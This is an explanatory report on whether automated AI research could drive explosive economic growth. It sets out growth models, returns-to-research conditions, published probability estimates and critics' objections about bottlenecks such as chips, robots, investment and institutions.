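# How likely is explosive economic growth from automated AI research, and could research bottlenecks prevent it?

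## What explosive growth means and where research enters the forecast

Explosive growth means that gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rises by 30% or more in a single year, which has never happened. People who think artificial intelligence could cause such growth usually argue that if AI systems can do the research that improves technology, and AI in particular, each advance could speed up the next. Others expect growth to stay far below 30% because of hard problems, scarce computing power, slow experiments or tasks that AI cannot speed up.

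The dispute involves two separate questions, whether AI progress would accelerate and whether the whole economy would. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do part or all of the research and development behind better AI systems, directly affects AI progress. If it compresses years of AI progress into months, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The explosion is "software-driven" if it comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. World output also depends on many other things, including farms, hospitals, building sites and power stations.

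### Thirty per cent a year

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. At that pace output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, whereas at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years to double and grows by about a third in a decade. Present growth is close to 3%. In July 2026 the International Monetary Fund projected 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Australian Industry Group (2026), an employers' association.

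In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count growth as explosive only if output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a war or a disaster does not count. They mean output as statistical agencies measure it, so a leap in AI capability that did not show up in the national accounts would not qualify.

Growth has sped up before. In the historical series that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took millennia and the second took a few centuries, and a curve through those points goes to infinity in 2047. But income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend does not produce explosive growth. Which trend to extend depends on why growth sped up and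 why it then stopped accelerating.

### The equation for ideas

Most of the literature answers with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, or for AI the quality of the software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are.

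The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of discovery rises when more researchers work at the same time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". With λ at 0.5, a laboratory must quadruple its staff to double its pace, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect".

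Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises when the research team stays the same size, so steady progress requires ever more research effort. In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of effort, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research". If effort grows by 4% a year and r is one half, technology grows by 2% a year.

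Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so research effort E rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, each advance raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate still falls as software improves, even though no humans are involved in the research.

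With hypothetical values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.6 and each doubling of A takes about 81% as long as the one before. All the doublings together take only about 5.3 times as long as the first, at which point A reaches infinity in the equation. This is called hyperbolic growth. If β is 1.0 instead, r falls to 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth slows over time.

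Ord treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as a sign of where it must stop applying, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation and physics set limits. The model's useful implication is that growth could keep accelerating through a long stretch of progress before then.

A weaker point is the assumption that effort rises in proportion to A. This is natural when AI gets cheaper to run, because people can then run more copies, but much less obvious when AI gets smarter. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in the second case, and add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The assumption could therefore lead to an estimate of acceleration that is too low as well as one that is too high.

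The definition of r and the symbols in it vary between papers. Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β, so the example above with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5 has an r of 1.3 there and 1.6 here. Both versions have a threshold of 1, so a mix-up is easy to miss. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has separate returns for efficiency (r_E) and capability (r_C), and the smaller of them (r*) must exceed 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses φ for 1 − β, so r becomes λ/(1−φ). Erdil and Besiroglu use φ for what this report calls β, and β for the returns to capital.

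### The loop that broke around 1880

The same equation offers an account of economic history. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine. If the world doubles its workers and factories, it can therefore make twice as much with the designs it already has. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles. Growth then depends on which inputs are accumulable, the economists' term for inputs that increase when output does. Machines are accumulable, for example, when firms reinvest their earnings in them.

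For most of history people were accumulable in this sense, because more food supported a larger population. More ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then, from about 1880, families in the industrialising countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output went into higher incomes and better schooling instead of population growth, which broke the feedback loop. According to Davidson, this is why growth stopped accelerating. It has since held steady because the number of researchers kept rising fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

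The evidence for the old loop is suggestive. Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions long isolated from one another, whose ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia also started with better crops and animals to domesticate. Many economic historians think instead that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, restoring the loop gives less reason to expect explosive growth, although growth could jump again.

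AI labour could supply the missing link because it can be accumulated. Output can be spent on chips that run AI workers, and those workers produce more output and more ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, estimates that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the total capacity of those chips has been doubling about every ten months, far faster than any human population has ever grown.

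The share of the economy that AI can take over matters as much as r. Suppose output is A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to K. Suppose also that K grows in step with output and that machines do all the research in every field. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then accelerates if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, which is the same as r + α > 1.

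A well-known estimate of r for technology across the US economy is only about one third. If people still do the rest of the work, α is also about one third, the share of income that now goes to capital. The sum is two thirds, so automating all research would not produce an explosion. If machines can do the other work too, α approaches 1 and the condition holds easily. Meeting the condition means only that growth accelerates, and it could do so for a long time before reaching 30% a year.

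### From an automated laboratory to the world economy

A forecaster who expects automated AI research to cause explosive growth has to accept four things:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research with little or no human help.
2. AI progress then accelerates.
3. The gains reach the rest of the economy.
4. Nothing else keeps growth below 30% a year.

AI's ability to do research is improving quickly. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, estimates that AI now completes 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in 2026.

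Even fully automated research can fail to keep accelerating if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if researchers run short of data or of chips for experiments. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

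Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI progress could accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. They separate the narrow capability to improve algorithms from the broad capability to do economically valuable work. Only the narrow capability feeds back into AI research. In the example where λ − β is 0.3, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.3%. If each 1% gain also weakens the link from efficiency to broad capability by more than 0.3%, growth in broad capability slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

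This could happen if AI became excellent at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making code run faster, but lacked the data to get much better at nursing or running a construction site. The authors admit that this split is a strong simplification. Checkable tasks already include much of programming and mathematics, which have economic value of their own, and skill at them may carry over to work that is harder to check. Still, the split describes a coherent scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in a few data centres while growth outside them stays fairly ordinary.

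Explosive growth could also happen without any acceleration in AI research. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If each machine can build enough others in a year, output grows very fast even if technology doesn't improve. Using a similar model, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate from chip prices and a standard estimate of the brain's computing power that an AI equivalent of one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved about 20% of its income could then exceed 30% growth without any technical progress.

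That result depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out the cost of robots, and a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices. Cheaper chips would make it more likely.

A one-off jump in output could also be enough for explosive growth. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, AI takes over 90% of tasks, with a realistic assumption about how much the remaining 10%, which still need people, limit total output. Output rises a hundredfold and then levels off. If the rise took ten years, growth would average 58% a year, and the average would fall below 30% only if it took more than about 17 years. The calculation assumes practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, which today's stock of chips could not supply.

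In practice the two accelerations would probably help each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a technological loop, in which advances in one field of research speed up others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, explosive growth depends on whether the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, so neither has to do so alone.

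### Blockers, drags and conditional odds

An obstacle is a blocker if it keeps growth below the explosive threshold by itself, and a drag if it only slows or delays growth. The same obstacle can be either, depending on the values assumed. For example, Trammell and Korinek put the share of land and other scarce natural resources in the economy at no more than 5%. In their model with automated production and steady technical progress, a 5% share caps long-run growth at 20 times the growth rate of technology. Scarce resources are therefore a drag if technology improves by 2% a year, which puts the cap at 40%, but a blocker if it improves by 1% a year, which puts the cap at 20%.

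Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to delay AI's economic effects but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their main precedent is England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers at home, which smugglers defeated. They concede that large data centres are easier to find than a smuggled blueprint, which weakens the precedent. A ten-year delay is only a drag if the forecast has no deadline, but it may be a blocker if the question is whether explosive growth comes by 2040.

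Some published probabilities of explosive growth are conditional on advanced AI arriving, so they can't be compared directly with unconditional ones. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Their estimate is unconditional, since it includes the chance that the AI never arrives. They report Davidson's estimate as 30% for this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. If such AI has an 80% chance of arriving in time, and explosive growth is impossible without it, Davidson's estimate becomes 24% unconditionally, compared with Erdil and Besiroglu's 50%. Conditional on such AI, Davidson's estimate is 30% and theirs is about 63%.

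## The view that hard research is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including the objection that research may be harder than expected. They think this is "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth (a 1% to 10% probability on their scale). They accept that ideas are getting harder to find, but argue that once AI can do people's jobs, growth depends very little on research and could reach 30% a year even if technology stopped improving.

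The rating is conditional on such AI existing, so it does not apply if research is too hard for anyone to build it. It also covers research across the whole economy, so poor returns to AI research could rule out an intelligence explosion and leave the rating almost unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu seem to hold that combination of views. According to Metacast's page for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast interview, they think an intelligence explosion is implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

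### How little research has to contribute

The feedback loop described in the previous section is strongest if doubling the accumulable inputs, which now include AI workers, doubles output even before technology improves. Output could rise by less, for instance because nobody can double the supply of land. If d is the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^d. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if r + d > 1, which is the earlier condition r + α > 1 with d in place of α.

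Their r is 0.32, the US estimate given earlier as about one third, which comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that r, d has to exceed only 0.68, a value at which doubling every accumulable input would raise output by just 60%. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu said that estimates for the US put d close to 1. If d is 0.95, r has to exceed only 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate, so research would have to be far harder than it now appears to break the loop.

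Hard research is more likely to prevent explosive growth if inputs are also scarce. If shortages of land or energy reduced d to 0.75 and r were 0.2, their sum would be 0.95 and growth would not accelerate.

The condition also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power (r + d − 1)/(1/β + d). With r at 0.32 and both d and λ at 1, that power is about 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18%. Growth would then take about 120 years to rise from 3% a year to 30%, but less than 30 years to rise from 10% to 30%. With these values, the feedback from research would not bring growth to 30% this century unless something else raised growth first.

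### Multiplying AI workers

That lift comes from investment. Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and make output proportional to the number of workers, human and AI, raised to the power 0.7, times other capital raised to the power 0.3. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends 70% of the savings on AI workers, the split that gives the fastest long-run growth. Using 2019 US figures, the growth rate is about 1,262 × s / c^0.7, where c is the cost in dollars of adding one AI worker.

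Their value of $15,000 for c assumes software that needs as much computation as the human brain, about 10^15 calculations a second, and runs on Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023. The table applies the formula to this and other costs. Like the original calculation, it ignores the fact that equipment wears out and ages.

| Cost of adding one AI worker | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Saving needed for 30% growth |
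|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 57% | 10% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $37,500 | 16% | 38% |
| $85,000 | 9% | 67% |
| $150,000 | 6% | about 100% |

Even for 2023, $15,000 was on the low side. A $30,000 chip running at 40% of its capacity does the work of about 1.6 brains, so the chip alone costs about $19,000 per AI worker. Adding Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate for three years of electricity brings the total to $37,500. Chips also go out of date quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the economy loses 30% of its equipment each year, it has to save 40% of output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but it is a lot to expect of the whole world.

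Falling prices have since strengthened Erdil and Besiroglu's case. They expected the cost of computation to halve every two and a half years, which would reduce a cost of $15,000 in 2023 to about $6,000 now. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, according to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of reports from Epoch AI, the research institute where they wrote their paper. But that is the price of matching an older model. An AI able to replace most workers would have to be better than today's best models, and might cost more to run.

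01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, roughly estimates that a frontier AI worker cost $691 to $1,440 a month in March 2026, or about $25,000 to $52,000 over three years. At those prices, the formula would require saving of 29% to 48%. The prices include the AI company's profit margin, so the hardware costs less. The 2023 estimate still looks right to within a factor of a few, at least for work done on a computer.

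Physical work is a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out robots, though they note that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. In the interview, Besiroglu estimated that people could do roughly 30% of US work remotely. If the other 70% of AI workers each needed a $100,000 robot, the average cost per AI worker would be $85,000, and an economy saving 20% would grow by 9% a year. If robots cost $20,000, the average would fall to $29,000, and the saving rate needed for 30% growth would fall to about 32%. Mass production could bring prices down that far, but Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories have to build each robot.

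Besiroglu also said that AI workers costing around $100,000 a year could still produce explosive growth if the economy invested enough. By the paper's formula, the economy would have to invest 75% of all output, even if the $100,000 were paid only once.

### How fast investment can rise

With a saving rate of 20%, 14% of output in the model goes to AI workers. In 2024 the United States spent less than 2% of its output on all information-processing equipment, according to Trammell and Korinek. Spending on AI has grown very quickly since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but tripling is easier when the stock is small than when it already absorbs a tenth of the economy.

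Erdil and Besiroglu tested how delays between saving money and having new equipment in place affect growth. When the delay lasts about as long as the economy would otherwise take to grow by a factor of 2.7, growth falls to about 60% of its rate without delays. They conclude that they can ignore the effect, given how uncertain the other numbers are. But a reduction of that size would lower growth from 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, to 18%. With a typical delay of three years, growth would have to be 57% without delays to reach 30% with them. The formula gives that rate at a cost of $6,000 per worker, so cheap chips could make up for slow building, though expensive robots would lower growth further.

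Actual investment can differ greatly from the level a model implies is optimal. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that in GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They suggest the world may be investing too little, but concede that investors may see something the model leaves out. They also call the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

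### Automating production or automating research

Because of the investment argument, many economists expect automating ordinary work to raise growth more than automating research would. In their review, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. A fall in saving would not normally stop the acceleration, since higher returns on investment give people a reason to postpone consumption.

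Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. With r at one third, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of the population growth rate to one half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. Progress could be faster at first, as investment in automated laboratories rises, and those laboratories could bring forward the automation of everything else. The result also depends on r, which could be higher for AI software than for the economy as a whole.

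Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took the argument further in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that (roughly 20%) to private and public research spending, about half of the growth to workers having more and better equipment, and the rest to other causes, such as better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs than from automating research.

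They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling tissue samples or directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

Medical science is a favourable example for Erdil and Barnett because AI research, unlike medical research, happens mostly on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are expensive, the work tolerates trial and error, regulation is light, and the companies know the job well and have the data to train on. The steep rise in AI's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 fits the reply better than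 Erdil and Barnett's argument. They could still be right about where most of the economic value lies, since AI could automate research first even if automating other work is more valuable.

### The nine ratings

Each rating in the table is the probability that the objection prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use seven ratings: "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%), "very unlikely" (1–10%), "unlikely" (10–33%), "about as likely as not" (33–66%), "likely" (66–90%), "very likely" (90–99%) and "virtually certain" (above 99%).

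| Objection | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely (10–33%) | Strong economic and military incentives to use AI, and falling training costs |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely (10–33%) | Room to expand the use of land and energy at least a hundredfold |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely (10–33%) | A transition of 30 to 40 years looks like the slowest plausible case |
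| AI is too hard to align with what people want | Unlikely (10–33%) | It would have to leave about a quarter of tasks to people |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely (1–10%) | A low threshold for r, and growth from AI workers alone |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely (10–33%) | No consistent bias in past output figures for rich countries |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely (1–10%) | Such preferences probably cover only 5–10% of tasks |
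| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely (1–10%) | None of them made labour accumulable |
| Physical limits stop growth | Very unlikely (1–10%) | Present output is very far from those limits |

The ratings are judgements, and most aren't based on calculations. The rating for scarce inputs relies on calculation the most. After farming began, growth accelerated about thirtyfold before slow population growth became a bottleneck. From that single case, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu lowered this to "unlikely" because they examined specific candidates, such as land and energy, and found them unconvincing.

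Overall, they conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century. They call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. The objections are not independent, so multiplying the ratings together does not give the overall estimate.

The paper's unconditional estimate, also about 50%, only just fits that verdict. If the AI has an 80% chance of arriving, as assumed earlier, the estimate implies a probability of about 63% if it does arrive, near the top of the 33–66% range.

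### Hammond's criticism

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. Hammond's main objection is that the models behind such forecasts are too sensitive to the returns to accumulable inputs. Growth continues forever if those returns are exactly constant, eventually fades if they are slightly lower, and sends output to infinity if they are slightly higher. Hammond also expects r to drift towards zero, which would raise the 0.68 threshold towards 1.

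If this objection were right about r, it would defeat the feedback argument. It would weaken the investment argument much less, because diminishing returns can take a long time to matter. With no technical progress, output would have to grow about 500,000-fold before the growth rate halved if d were 0.95, and about 500-fold if d were 0.9. Growth slows quickly only when d is around 0.8, where it would fall from 30% to 15% in about 13 years. The knife edge determines what happens in the very long run, but growth can pass 30% well before then.

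Hammond also doubts that AI workers would stay productive as their numbers grew. He points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of each extra worker very low. The standard answer is that workers' equipment matters more than their number. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, 30% of investment goes into other capital, so AI workers do not run short of tools, though in practice some of those tools would be slow to build.

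Another objection is that demand will limit growth. A pizzeria that keeps getting more efficient eventually runs out of people who want more pizza, and Hammond argues that people, as the final consumers, limit the whole economy in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this limit is far off. Giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude, even without new products. Output statistics also include investment, so a boom in building data centres and robots would count as growth even if consumption lagged.

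Hammond's point about institutions is harder to answer. Hammond thinks that present-day institutions could not survive growth close to 30%, and that forecasting such growth means forecasting a change of regime, including large violations of property rights. No model in this literature includes that. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, as evidence that 30% is within reach, but China was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they had done. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year above the threshold, while Hammond has sustained growth in mind.

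### Whether AI can replace nearly all labour

All of these results assume that AI can do nearly everything people are paid to do. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate, the economist Matt Clancy argues that AI will reach that point too slowly to cause explosive growth. Clancy points to "a billion little bottlenecks", such as licensing rules, missing training data, crops that take a season to grow and customers who want to deal with a person. Together these might prevent explosive growth, though none would alone. Clancy adds that people have been automating work for more than a century without growth accelerating.

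Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. Automating more work also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which gives companies a stronger reason to automate them. Clancy responds that this incentive has always existed.

The GATE model partly supports Besiroglu's view. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles to it: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation. But the model leaves out robots and the time firms take to adopt new technology, which are two of the bottlenecks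 Clancy has in mind.

AI workers already seem to be limited more by the range of things they can do than by their number. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running on frontier models at the same time, compared with a US labour force of about 165 million.

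Clancy put the probability of explosive growth from AI that can do most or all human tasks at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Their definition of explosive growth was stricter than the paper's and required growth to stay at ten times its usual rate for at least a decade.

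## The view that automated AI research would start explosive growth

AI might speed up growth long before it can replace most workers, if it first takes over the research that improves software and chips. Davidson and colleagues have built the most detailed model of this view. In their best-known result, growth starts to accelerate without limit once AI does about 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research.

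Korinek and his coauthors call growth "explosive" when its rate keeps rising, even if it starts low. This differs from defining explosive growth as 30% a year, and an economy could meet either definition without meeting the other. Korinek did the work at the University of Virginia while also advising Anthropic on economics, and he now works at the company's Anthropic Institute.

### Two loops

The amount of AI labour in the world depends on three things multiplied together: how many chips there are, how fast each one is, and how efficiently software uses them. Better software or better chips therefore add AI researchers, who can then improve both further, in what is called the technological loop.

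Ord describes an early version of this view, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AI does the work of improving computers, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, each generation of chips has taken more researchers than the last, a difficulty that Solomonoff's version omits and the 2026 model includes.

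In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, firms spend part of the extra output on chips, and the chips run more AI workers. Ordinary machines produce only a weak version of this loop, since each extra machine adds less when there are no extra people to work with it. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues judge the loop by whether a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

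Estimates that leave out the feedback loops are far lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. He multiplied the share of jobs AI is likely to affect by the fraction of tasks it could do in those jobs and by the productivity gain on each task. In the podcast interview *Will AI transform economic growth?* (Phillips and Korinek, 2026), Korinek accepted this as a reasonable description of the AI of 2024, but objected that it ignores later progress and the feedback from AI to AI research.

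### The condition for acceleration

In symbols, growth accelerates if

f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + (r_G / ℓ) × f_G > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_G in all other research. Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding field, and ℓ is labour's share of income.

If the stock of AI labour rises by 10% and AI does half of all software research, effective research effort rises by about 5%. With an r_S of 1, software eventually becomes 5% better, which adds another 5% to AI labour. Hardware research works the same way.

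Other research, on medicines or crops for example, adds to AI labour only by making the world richer, so that it can buy more chips. The extra output also pays for ordinary machines, which raise output again, and dividing by ℓ accounts for this. If labour earns 60% of income, a 1% improvement in general technology eventually raises output by about 1.7%. In production, the same multiplier exactly offsets labour's 60% share of output, so f_Y has a weight of 1.

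The sum of the four terms is the size of the next increase relative to the last. If the sum is 0.8, the first 10% increase leads to a further 8%, then 6.4%, and the effect dies away. If the sum is 1.2, the next increases are 12% and then 14.4%, and growth accelerates.

For the returns to research, Davidson and colleagues use historical estimates: about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. With a labour share of 60%, the condition becomes

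f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_G > 1

The table shows how much of the work AI would have to take over for the sum to reach 1, with these values and with two more pessimistic sets.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Original values | Hardware value of 1 instead of 5 | All research values halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% | 28% | 23% |
| All research, no production | 15% | 40% | 31% |
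| Software and hardware research | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | Impossible |
| Production only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Where the table shows 100%, even complete automation only brings the sum to the threshold, so growth would be fast but steady. Software research alone is at 100% with the original values, so a purely software-driven intelligence explosion is a borderline case in this model. Even a little automation elsewhere would push the sum past the threshold.

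The percentages look low because of how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use the standard Cobb-Douglas form, in which 10% more work on the automated tasks always raises total output by a fixed percentage, however far the human tasks fall behind. Taken literally, this means an economy where AI does 13% of the work could produce any amount of output while people did the other 87% much as before. Davidson and colleagues state that this form rules out bottlenecks. In an extended version of the model, they find that bottlenecks do not prevent acceleration if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

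Recent growth figures are a reason to doubt the simple version. The summary cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation required for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends increase AI labour of a given quality about tenfold each year. If AI did just 1% of the tasks in production, the Cobb-Douglas form implies that this increase would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. World growth is still close to 3%, so either AI has taken over well under 1% of tasks as the model defines them, or the form overstates how much abundant AI labour can raise output while people still do most of the work.

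The condition also treats the automated shares as fixed, which makes acceleration look less likely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress raises the share of research tasks that AI can do, so an economy below the threshold one year could cross it the next. But the same paper objects to counting AI labour only by its quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

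### How much depends on chips

When AI does 13% of the tasks everywhere, hardware research supplies two thirds of the sum. Automating a given share of it does five times as much for acceleration as automating the same share of production, and about nine times as much as automating the same share of other research. (The summary says about ten times for production, which doesn't match the paper's own values.)

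The high value reflects Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Phillips and Korinek, keeping that pace has required roughly 8% more chip scientists each year. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year, and 41 divided by 8 is about 5. By this measure, extra effort has produced far more progress in chip research than in most other fields.

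Research may not account for all of the hardware progress. Ord notes that Moore's law also required growing amounts of capital. If half the progress came from more expensive factories and equipment, the value for hardware would fall to 2.5 and the economy-wide threshold would rise to about 20%. If the value were 1, the same as for software, the threshold would be 28%, more than double the original figure but still far below the near-complete automation required by the argument from multiplying AI workers.

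Physical limits could lower the value further. Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the ultimate limits of computation, so progress could stall until somebody found a replacement for silicon and built the industry to make it. AI researchers could shorten the design work, but bringing a new kind of chip into production also takes time.

The hardware value also comes from a period when the number of chip researchers grew by roughly 8% a year, whereas automation could multiply research effort many times over within a year or two. Applying the value of 5 to automated research therefore extrapolates well beyond the data, and the true value could be higher or lower. Cunningham and colleagues say that future work should measure returns under such unusual conditions and estimate the acceleration condition for a model that includes economic loops.

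### A singularity in six years

In the paper's most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and AI progress starts from recent trends. Within six years, simulated growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output.

The sum in this case is about 1.33. Software research contributes 1, and the 5% automation elsewhere contributes 0.33, including 0.25 from hardware research. With a hardware value of 1, the sum is 1.13 and growth still accelerates, though it would take longer. The software value matters more, because if it were below about 0.67, the sum would be less than 1 even with the original hardware value, and there would be no singularity.

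Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress that it leaves out bottlenecks. It shows that the model allows a short timescale when one sector is fully automated and already improving very quickly. The date deserves much less weight than the finding that growth would accelerate, because it holds only if every step between now and the singularity happens at the pace the equations allow.

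It also assumes an advance that has not yet happened. Anthropic estimates that AI does 26% of the company's research and development. If AI did the same share of software research across the industry, that would add 0.26 to the sum, and AI would have to do about 11% of the tasks in all other sectors for growth to accelerate. Anthropic's figure includes work that people still supervise, which doesn't quite fit the model's definition of automation, so 0.26 may be too high.

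### From acceleration to 30% a year

Crossing the threshold doesn't determine when growth will reach 30%. According to the summary, output may take "many decades" to diverge when the loops are only just strong enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, feedback from research took about 120 years to raise growth from 3% to 30%. The 2026 simulation is much faster, mainly because it starts with software and chips, which already improve many times faster than the economy grows.

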